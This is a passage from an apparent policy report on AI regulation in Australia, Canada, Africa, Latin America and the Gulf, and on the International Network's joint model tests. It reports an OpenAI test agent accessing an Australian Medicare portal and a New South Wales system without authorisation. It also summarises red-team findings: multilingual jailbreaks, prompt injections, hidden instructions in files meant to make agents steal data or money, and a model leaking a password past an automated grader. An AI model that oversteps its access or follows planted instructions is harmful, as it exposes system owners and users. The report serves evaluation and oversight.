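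The five-day deadline might not have applied anyway, because the EU's deadlines cover serious incidents and Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact. The breach was probably minor on its own, but OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A hundred minor breaches by one company's agents would worry a regulator that could see them together. However, Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of Californian and EU incident rules by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report.

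The Australian government itself caused the last nine days of the delay. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, also learned of the weakness that day. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. An adviser to the responsible minister had suggested briefing the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

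### What Australia could compel

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. At the hearing, Kwon said the company was trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions".

Existing reporting duties fall mainly on the victims of an attack. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, and organisations that hold personal information must disclose breaches likely to cause serious harm. Neither duty helps when the victim doesn't know about the attack, and Kwon agreed that this one might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI says it never intended the agent to do this.

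The Australian AI Safety Institute had opened only a few months earlier. The government announced it in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding. Its role is to test and monitor new AI technology, advise ministers on legislation and support regulators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The announcement created no new binding obligations, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*.

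The institute can therefore test a model that anybody can use, or one that a developer offers for testing. It could not have required OpenAI to hand over the agent or records of what it did in June. Testing OpenAI's public products would not have given much warning either, because this agent was internal and lacked their usual safeguards.

### The November plan

The Australian government decided to regulate AI before it knew of the breach. In July 2026 it replaced its voluntary approach with a plan for mandatory Australian AI Standards and a new Office of AI. The specific commitments listed in White & Case's *Australian AI Update* are about copyright and data centres.

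On 10 November ministers announced that the standards would also cover the safety of frontier models. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
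- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia would therefore separate testing from enforcement, much as British MPs have proposed. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

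There is no draft of Australia's reporting requirement yet, and ministers haven't said which companies would count as frontier developers, which incidents they would have to report or how soon. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies would have to report "immediately". The government's rapid review of the breach recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

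The review did suggest a useful definition of what to report, covering "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". A company would have to report what its model did even if the damage was small. The Medicare breach would clearly qualify under this definition, but probably not under one based on serious harm.

The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors could argue about the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Albanese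 gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have been illegal under the new laws.

### Protecting companies that report

Australia's "limited use" protections already restrict how authorities can use what a company voluntarily tells them about a cyber incident. The rapid review suggested something similar for AI developers. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence went further in its final report. It recommended that regulators be barred from using a developer's mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

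The argument for this protection is strong. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects a penalty for whatever it finds has less reason to search. But if the developer's report is the only evidence that anything happened, a regulator forbidden to use it may have no basis for an independent investigation and so no case, in which event the protection would be close to immunity.

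One solution would be to protect what a company says in a prompt report and punish late reporting separately. OpenAI could then have written to Canberra in mid-August without risk, but would have faced a possible penalty for waiting until September. The committee's protection could be compatible with this, but the bill would have to distinguish clearly between a report's content and its timing.

The committee also wants independent evaluators to work inside frontier companies with "employee-like access". Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not have to send its own staff to every laboratory in California. This would work only if the US government allowed foreign institutes in, and in September Britain could not count on that.

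Australian security agencies have suggested letting companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence". Both companies say this would require changes to copyright law, but Australian rights holders disagree.

Testing will require staff, whoever does it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those workers were in the plan. The committee has recommended more money for the institute, which seems essential if the institute is to assess frontier models as well as advise on them.

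### New South Wales and its own agencies

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, already requires its own agencies to use an AI Assessment Framework. An agency that wants to use AI must assess the project against the state's ethical principles, record the risks and explain how it will reduce them. It refers projects that remain high-risk to a review committee.

Suppose a state health agency wants software that decides which patients a nurse should call first. Its staff would have to ask whether the software treats groups of patients unfairly, what happens to their data and who is responsible for a wrong decision. If the answers are poor, the agency can change the project or drop it. The assessment can also give the agency a reason to put better terms in its contract, including a promise from the supplier to report faults.

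But the framework applies only when an agency decides to use AI. When OpenAI's agent breached a New South Wales government system in the autumn, nobody in the state government had bought the agent or given it a task, so the state could have assessed all its own AI projects perfectly and still been exposed.

### Canada's voluntary code

Canada's government proposed a reporting duty in 2022. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to notify a minister as soon as feasible if the system's use caused material harm or was likely to. Critics complained that the bill left its central definitions to later regulations. It died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills.

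Even that duty might not have covered a case like the Medicare breach. The agent was being tested, so lawyers could have disputed whether anyone was "using" it, and a breach involving a few files of statistics may not amount to material harm.

Canada is left with a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI, published in September 2023. Early signatories included the Canadian companies Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus. Signatories commit to assessing risks, carrying out adversarial testing and keeping a database of incidents reported after deployment. Breaking the code carries no penalty, and it doesn't ask companies to send their incident reports to the government. If an American developer's agent opened files on a Canadian health portal, the code would give the Canadian government no right to be told.

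Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's funding. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out projects the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research organisation, funds work by independent scientists. The institute belongs to the International Network, and its remit includes testing frontier models.

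The government has since renamed the institute and plans to expand it under its 2026 strategy, AI for All. But only a new law could give it a right to test models or to be told about incidents.

### The case for sectoral rules

Australia and Canada left most AI rules to existing regulators for much the same reasons as Britain and India. A general law might also duplicate existing rules and add costs. In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, said economy-wide AI rules should be a last resort. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the same year that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

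Under its National AI Plan, Australia reviewed its laws on copyright, health care and medical devices one by one, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The Attorney-General's Department lists safety priorities from July 2026 that still divide the work among ministers. For example, the communications minister leads on a digital duty of care and the employment minister on safety at work. By then Albanese was already calling the old approach "sector by sector" and promising a single national framework, according to Computer Weekly.

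Critics of sectoral rules can now point to the Medicare breach. It affected a health website, but no doctor, hospital or health agency was using the agent. The breach resulted from how OpenAI ran its tests, which no Australian regulator was responsible for overseeing. Even a good review of the rules on medical software would have made no difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said at the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, so a duty on developers now seems less likely to drive them away. Nobody has drafted the law yet, and they may object once they see its deadlines and penalties. But a company can report an incident without handing over its model or delaying a launch, so Canada could require incident reports and leave most of its other AI rules with the regulators it has.

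## Africa, Latin America and the Gulf: draft laws, regional strategies and early institutions

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have each drafted a general AI law that would put duties on companies that build AI. When Schwab and colleagues closed their survey at the end of July 2026, none of the four bills had passed, and Kenya's has since suffered a setback. These countries also lack a public body that could test a frontier model. The eleven evaluation bodies in the survey are all in Europe, Asia, Australia or Canada.

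| Bill | Who would have duties | Who would test or check | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2026 | Providers and deployers | The companies themselves, then an AI commissioner | Senate committee advised against it (December 2026) |
| Nigeria, 2025 | Mainly providers | Providers, and auditors whom a regulator accredits | In committee (July 2026) |
| Brazil, 2023 | Providers and deployers | The companies themselves, under existing regulators | Senate passed it in 2024; in committee (July 2026) |
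| Chile, 2024 | Providers and deployers | The companies themselves | Stalled, without the new government's support |

### The African Union's strategy

The 55-member African Union (AU) endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It is mainly a development plan, covering skills, data, computing, investment and the use of AI in fields such as farming and health. On safety, it recommends that governments adopt technical standards and assess how AI affects people's rights. It doesn't set up a laboratory or give AU officials the right to question developers.

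The strategy has no dedicated fund and relies on member states, development agencies and private investors. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments set a $60 billion target for a proposed Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic money. Outside funding also affects what gets built, because a cloud company has much more reason to pay for courses in using its products than for people who look for faults in them.

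### Kenya's AI commissioner

Senator Karen Nyamu, who sponsored Kenya's AI bill, said, "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it" (Capital FM, *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*). Her bill would create an independent AI commissioner who could inspect premises, systems and records, demand information from providers, and impose fines. The commissioner would also conduct audits and monitor products after release (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026).

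The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. A system would count as high-risk if people use it in a critical sector, such as health care, farming or finance. As in South Korea, the ability to carry out cyberattacks would not by itself make a model high-risk. The commissioner could perhaps still ban such a model under the top category, which covers systems that pose severe threats.

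Providers and deployers would have to assess a high-risk system's risks and its effects on human rights before deploying it. Skipping the risk assessment could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The maximum for giving the commissioner false information or withholding a required report is 1 million shillings and six months in prison. A company would therefore face a lower maximum penalty for hiding an alarming assessment than for never doing one. The digest lists no duty to report serious incidents.

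Techweez (2026), a Kenyan technology site, argued in April that no Kenyan regulator can compel a Silicon Valley company to open its code for an audit. Kenya has had some success against a Californian company, though. In 2023 it suspended Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project co-founded by Sam Altman, and in 2025 the High Court ordered the scans deleted. But Worldcoin had staff and scanning devices in Kenya. A developer that serves its model over the internet may have neither, so the commissioner's power to inspect premises would be of little use against it.

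The bill would be easier to enforce against Kenyan companies, but they might find it impossible to comply. Suppose a company in Nairobi adapts an open-weight model to advise farmers. Farming is a high-risk sector under the bill, which Techweez says would require an audit trail for the training data. The company didn't train the original model and can't produce records that the model's developer never released. A better rule would require the company to report what it can find out, such as how often its finished product gives farmers dangerous advice.

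The Senate committee examining the bill had similar worries and rejected it because its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). In December the committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

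There is a case for waiting, because the ICT ministry has drafted a policy with its own governance structures and the data protection commissioner has drafted guidance on AI. Capital FM warned that these bodies could compete with Nyamu's commissioner. The National Assembly, Parliament's other chamber, is also considering a separate law and gave a committee a month to study AI in schools and health care, according to UA.News' *Kenyan committee given a month to report on AI in education*. John Kiarie, who chairs that committee, has backed closer scrutiny of what the government buys. A roadmap discussed at a webinar where he spoke would first list the AI systems already in use and might later require certificates for high-risk ones, according to The Standard's *MPs challenged to push for stronger oversight*.

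Kenya is also the only African founding member of the International Network, which it joined in November 2024 without a laboratory like Britain's. Membership gives Kenyan officials partners, testing methods and a chance to have Swahili included in joint tests, but no power over developers. The bill would give Kenya some of that power. If the Senate shelves it, Kenya will have no AI regulator to act on any faults it helps find in models.

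### Nigeria's auditors and South Africa's missing policy

Nigeria's digital economy bill would have a regulator accredit private auditors to check AI systems, much as financial regulators approve company auditors. Kenya's bill contains the same idea. This approach suits a country without a public laboratory, because the state needs only enough expertise to judge the auditors. But auditors without access to the model itself would mostly be checking the developer's paperwork.

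The Nigerian bill would also make providers assess risks, though Schwab and colleagues found that it doesn't require them to share the results with a named authority. A minister would have to publish a yearly report on compliance, which would be difficult if companies didn't have to share their assessments. The survey found no bans in the bill and no duty to report incidents. An audit might reveal a dangerous fault before release, but the developer wouldn't have to tell anyone about one that appeared later.

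South Africa is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions where the survey found nothing on any of its four subjects. The government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. The country's data protection law does restrict important decisions made entirely by computer. Under that law, a bank is accountable for refusing loans automatically, but the developer of the model behind the decision has no duty to assess the model's wider risks. South Africa put AI on the G20's agenda when it chaired the group in 2025, so it has had more influence over what other governments discuss than over the models its own citizens use.

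### Brazil's courts and data regulator

Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. The Senate's version would let regulators fine a company up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) for each violation, more than two hundred times Kenya's maximum. It would also require providers to report serious incidents, but Article 42 leaves an authority to set the deadline, and it hasn't yet done so. A developer in OpenAI's position after the Medicare breach could argue that a reasonable time for reporting had not yet passed.

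Brazil's existing binding provisions are in its criminal, electoral and judicial rules. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, wrote the only sector-specific document in the survey that covers all four subjects. The document requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in the courts. The electoral court's 2026 rules apply to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, but not to the company whose model generated it.

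A Brazilian regulator can nonetheless influence a developer. In July 2024 the data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data or face a daily fine. Meta switched off some generative features in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the order in late August, after Meta agreed to tell users what it was doing and make it easier for them to object. Meta had a good deal to lose in Brazil, which has more than 200 million people. But the ANPD could act only because the training involved personal data, so the same law wouldn't help against a model that was dangerous for some other reason.

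### Why Chile's bill lost support

Chile's government sent its AI bill to Congress in 2024. The bill's four mandatory provisions on evaluation would bind providers and deployers. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they didn't expect the bill to advance in its present form.

One of them said the government had replaced the text with a version modelled closely on the EU AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. Industry lobbying alone can't explain the bill's trouble. These groups may well have had incompatible objections, with some wanting fewer duties and others stronger rights, but their opposition left the government without an obvious ally. Both experts added that the administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported the bill. Chile's president can make Congress act faster on a bill by marking it urgent,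 so a government bill is hard to pass once the government has lost interest.

A milder measure seems to have worked in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed for the survey. The expert thought that specialised agencies could keep up with the technology better than a legislature, but accepted that relying on them is less democratic. The success is small, and the change was easy to make, since a shop can label its chatbot without help from the model's developer.

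Schwab and colleagues observe that countries with smaller AI industries tend to propose more ambitious AI laws. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, for example, are all drafting comprehensive bills. This is probably because these countries have few domestic AI developers to object. The Kenyan and Chilean bills suggest that this advantage doesn't last, because local businesses read a bill once it is close to passing and find that many of its duties would fall on them.

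About twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments signed the Santiago Declaration on AI in October 2023, and ministers agreed on a regional roadmap in Montevideo a year later. Both texts build on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and deal mostly with human rights, inclusion and the region's cultures. They are voluntary and don't oblige developers to let anyone test a model.

### The Emirates: large data centres and a new authority

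On 14 June 2026 the United Arab Emirates approved the creation of an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which merges three existing bodies and reports directly to the Cabinet. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. The authority will lead the national AI strategy, set standards for data and AI management, and ensure "compliance across federal entities", according to Zawya's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*.

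Researchers and lawyers describe the authority's powers differently. Schwab and colleagues list it as one of only four AI-specific bodies in their sample with enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* warns companies not to assume that it can regulate the private sector, and notes that the country has no general AI law. The two accounts are compatible if the authority can enforce its standards only within the federal government. Nothing in the official announcement suggests that the authority could make OpenAI change a model.

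The authority will also have to oversee work that it is supposed to promote. In April the Cabinet set a goal of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The first agents arrived in May, for work including tax audits and procurement, according to The National (2026). The authority is responsible for using such agents to speed up government and for raising the digital economy's share of national output. If one of its standards would delay the agents past the deadline, the same officials would have to choose between the standard and the deadline.

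The Emirates have plenty of computing power and technical skill. Abu Dhabi is building an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI is a partner in its first large cluster. Emirati researchers have trained the Falcon and Jais language models and could learn to test models too. But the country has no counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. Hosting a developer's servers doesn't entitle the government to examine the models on them, although it could ask for that access in return for land and power.

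Emirati documents contain nearly three quarters of the bans on loss of control that Schwab and colleagues found, including one on AI that hurts or deceives people on its own. These bans are in ethics principles that nobody enforces. The survey found no requirement anywhere in the country to report serious AI incidents.

The central bank has more practical influence. In its 2026 guidance, it tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The guidance isn't law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. An Emirati bank can therefore tell an American supplier that the bank needs the review to stay in business. The reviewers would look for weaknesses that threaten the bank, and probably wouldn't check whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

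### Who took part in the talks

Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

| Forum | African states | Latin American states | Gulf states |
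|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 (28 countries) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention (11 non-member negotiators) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| International Network, 2024 (9 countries and the EU) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them.

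Negotiating the convention gave states little control over frontier models. The convention covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues found that it gave its negotiators and signatories no duties aimed at general-purpose models. The African states missed a chance to influence the first AI treaty, and perhaps later ones that borrow its wording, but the five Latin American negotiators didn't gain a way to test or restrain a frontier model. Of the three forums in the table, the International Network gives its members the most direct route to practical experience of testing.

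### What to pay for first

Some researchers want lower-income countries to start testing early because they would be least able to absorb a serious failure. Schwab and colleagues, citing Malonza (2026), say these countries are also the least equipped to notice one. More than 30 million Kenyans, for example, use the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and many have no other quick way to pay. If an AI agent disabled it, the damage would spread within hours, and Kenya would have fewer specialists to call on than Britain in a similar attack. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, many of them at African institutions, argued for an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

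Others would spend scarce money on skills, computing and local languages first. The AU strategy largely reflects this view. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026), whose work Schwab and colleagues review, argue that international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of the global majority, and see national and regional strategies as the most practical response. A finance minister may also ask why Kenya should test a model that Britain has already tested, since both countries would be testing the same weights.

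Kenya has no right to see findings that Britain doesn't publish, and British testers are unlikely to find faults that appear only in Swahili or Hausa.

Kenya's AI strategy would cost about 152 billion shillings ($1.2 billion) over five years, and Capital FM found no dedicated money for it in the 2026/27 budget. An institute funded at the level of Britain's would take more than a third of the strategy's planned yearly spending, which would be hard to defend while universities lack computers. One funded at the level of Canada's would take about 3 percent. Most of the money should probably go to skills and computing, which future evaluators will need anyway, but that is no reason to postpone a small testing team.

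### What a small team could test

A small team should probably start by testing models in local languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. The model gave harmful help in less than 1 percent of cases in English, but in 53 percent in Zulu and 16 percent in Guarani, which millions of people speak in Paraguay. GPT-4 has since been replaced several times, and newer models may do much better. Finding out requires repeating the test, which needs no special access.

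The work would mostly take people's time. Suppose a team writes 500 requests, translates them into six languages and asks each one five times, because a model's answers vary. If two speakers of the language spend a minute on each of the 15,000 answers, the reading alone takes 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. The team could use another AI model to mark the answers, but that model might be weak in the same languages, so people would still have to check a good sample. Reviewers need to understand both the language and the danger, because someone who speaks fluent Hausa but knows no chemistry may not notice that an answer about explosives is accurate.

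Open-weight models allow deeper tests, but hardware then becomes the constraint. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes in a compact format, so the team would need at least nine processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. The UN Development Programme estimated in 2024 that only 5 percent of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. The Emirates have no such shortage and could lend their neighbours substantial testing capacity by setting aside a tiny part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

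Money for staff and computers wouldn't be enough for a team in Nairobi or Santiago to test the most capable closed models, because the team would usually have only a paying customer's access. The World Internet Conference recommends turning evaluation tools, methods and case studies into shared resources that more countries can use. That would help with the language tests immediately, but it wouldn't provide access to unreleased models.

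## Joint testing by the International Network: what shared evaluation has produced

Members of the International Network have published three joint tests of AI models, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The work produced thousands of translated test questions and plenty of evidence that the same model can look safe in one laboratory and unsafe in another. The tests provided little information about today's frontier models, which didn't exist when the last test ended.

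### Members, coordinator and the American role

Germany and Italy were among the ten countries that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, but neither became a founding member of the International Network. Digital Watch lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

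After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members have also met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice. Members supply their own staff and computers for the joint tests, and the test reports mention no common budget.

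The United States hosted the first meeting and helped lead the first test. American officials also contributed to the second test, but the full reports on the second and third tests don't list the US among the participants. The other nine founders took part in both. Testers in the third still used software from the US institute to run one of the hacking benchmarks. The network needs the United States more than it needs most other members, because most frontier developers are American and the US government delayed British access to their models in September 2026.

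| Results published | Led by | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of three tests | Maths, reading, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Harmful requests, hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) | Two unnamed models in each part | 9 in the fraud and leaks part | AI agents |

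### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The institutes knew that good models had probably mastered these questions, but they wanted to compare their own testing methods, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

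Teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on a set of primary-school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States, although all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final number. A model that reaches the limit before it states its answer gets no mark, even if its reasoning is right. After the teams fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

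A larger gap appeared on a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Its score, F1, combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "river Nile" and the model writes "river Nile in Egypt", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

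The British team measured an F1 score of 73.3 percent, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, whereas the others kept theirs basic. No team had made a mistake this time. The American score is the better guide to what the model can do for a user who puts effort into prompting, which matters for misuse, while the lower scores are probably closer to what a casual user gets.

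The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so members discussed how native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages

The next exercise included those speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The testers tried two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though the testers used only part of it in some languages. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Speakers of each language then marked the answers too, and their verdict counted if the two disagreed.

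On average, the human markers accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Answers in other languages were generally slightly worse than those in English, though all results were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. On privacy, however, the English answers were less acceptable than those in some other languages.

Prompt injections, which try to get round a model's instructions, exposed the largest weaknesses. When the Japanese team tried a set of 251 on one model, 63.7 percent succeeded in Japanese but only 26.3 percent in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem. These rates may not apply to finished products, because the testers put the owner's instructions and the attack into a single message, while many products keep them apart.

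In the hacking part of the exercise, Britain ran 40 tasks in English and Korean and 13,000 prompts supplied by France, each ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary for the Paris summit, gives no success rates and includes a warning not to treat any of the results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

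### How the grader changed the result

The Japanese team's results show how much a safety score can depend on who grades the answers. The team compared the automated grader's verdicts with those of people on 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers, of 400 | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marked unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| People marked unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Marked unacceptable by people but not by the grader | 40 | 19 |

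Suppose two governments refuse to buy any model that gives unacceptable answers more than 15 percent of the time. One relies on the grader, finds a rate of 10 percent for the model in the first column and buys it, while the other pays people to read the same answers, finds a rate of 20 percent and rejects it.

No single correction converts the grader's scores into human scores, because the right correction depends on the model. People found twice as many unacceptable answers as the grader did for one model and 2.7 times as many for the other. To find the correction for a given model, people have to read a good sample of its answers.

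The grader's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. It also missed some obvious failures. In one French test, the model had instructions not to reveal the password "Delta012". When the tester asked for the password, the model refused but added that the password was not "Delta012", and the grader marked the secret as kept.

Human marks aren't a perfect standard either. The Japanese annotators could see the grader's verdicts and the model's name while they worked, which may have biased their marks towards the grader's. This may partly explain why they never accepted an answer that the grader had rejected. Annotators also disagreed with one another. An English and a French annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to act on.

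Translation can change what a test question asks. An English request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Another question tested whether the models would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotator pointed out that this copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so whether the request involves infringement could depend on the country.

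### Agents that fail safely

The third exercise tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). It added Hindi and dropped Malay and Cantonese. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and the Hindi translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

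Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing them. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, and the agent had to not follow it. The rest were vague or unexpectedly risky, so the agent had to ask for clarification or leave out sensitive details.

Human markers passed a larger, closed model on about 46 percent of tasks on average and a smaller, open-weight one on about 23 percent. Both rates are well below those for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks had changed, but it suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

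A low pass rate could also mean that an agent was incompetent. In English, the agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of faults in the tools or translations. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team that marked the Farsi answers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and concluded that the agents were worse at following them. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

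The French team therefore wanted a separate score for each kind of task. On privacy tasks with hidden instructions, the closed model passed 92 percent in French and 84 percent in English. On harmless tasks, it passed 52 percent in French and 72 percent in English. An overall score would hide both differences.

Drawing on the previous exercise, members used two automated graders and kept the graders' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators. One grader still disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language.

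### What the settings did

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part of the third exercise on two open-weight models, which the report calls E and F. They changed one setting at a time and repeated each task ten times.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on one set of tasks and about a tenth on a harder set. The testers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set fell by 39 percent, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's closing list of findings attributes this result to the wrong model.

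Doubling the computing allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. This seems to contradict a July 2026 warning from Britain's institute that tests with a low computing allowance can understate a model's hacking ability. The results probably differ because of the models tested. Model E used up its allowance repeating plans that had already failed, but a more capable agent may use the extra tokens productively. A limit that was more than enough for a model in 2025 could therefore be too low for a newer one.

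Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of the 10 attempts to fail. A search of the transcripts found signs of such faults in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may be too low.

### Relying on another country's test

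Suppose Kenya wants to rely on a British test of a new model instead of repeating the work. Kenyan officials would need to know which version Britain tested, whether the model's filters were on and which languages the testers used. They would also need the instructions, computing allowance and number of attempts, and an estimate of the grader's error rate. Without these details, they couldn't tell whether a score of 80 percent was better or worse than the 85 percent another institute had reported for a rival model.

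The institutes have to agree on these things before the test because they may be unable to resolve them afterwards. In the 2024 pilot, three skilled teams that met every week still got scores on school maths that differed by more than five points. They found the reason only because they could share their code and transcripts, which was easy because anybody could download the model. A developer that gives one institute access to an unreleased model may not let that institute share the transcripts with nine others.

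For the second exercise, members agreed in advance to use the same prompting methods for the hacking tests and ran all of those tests on Inspect, the British institute's software. They reported that this sped up the review.

A shared method can still be a poor one. If every institute used the same lenient grader, for example, they would all miss the same dangerous answers. Institutes need common settings for tests whose results they want to compare, but some should also try other methods, as the French and Korean teams did in the third exercise.

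### What the tests leave unanswered

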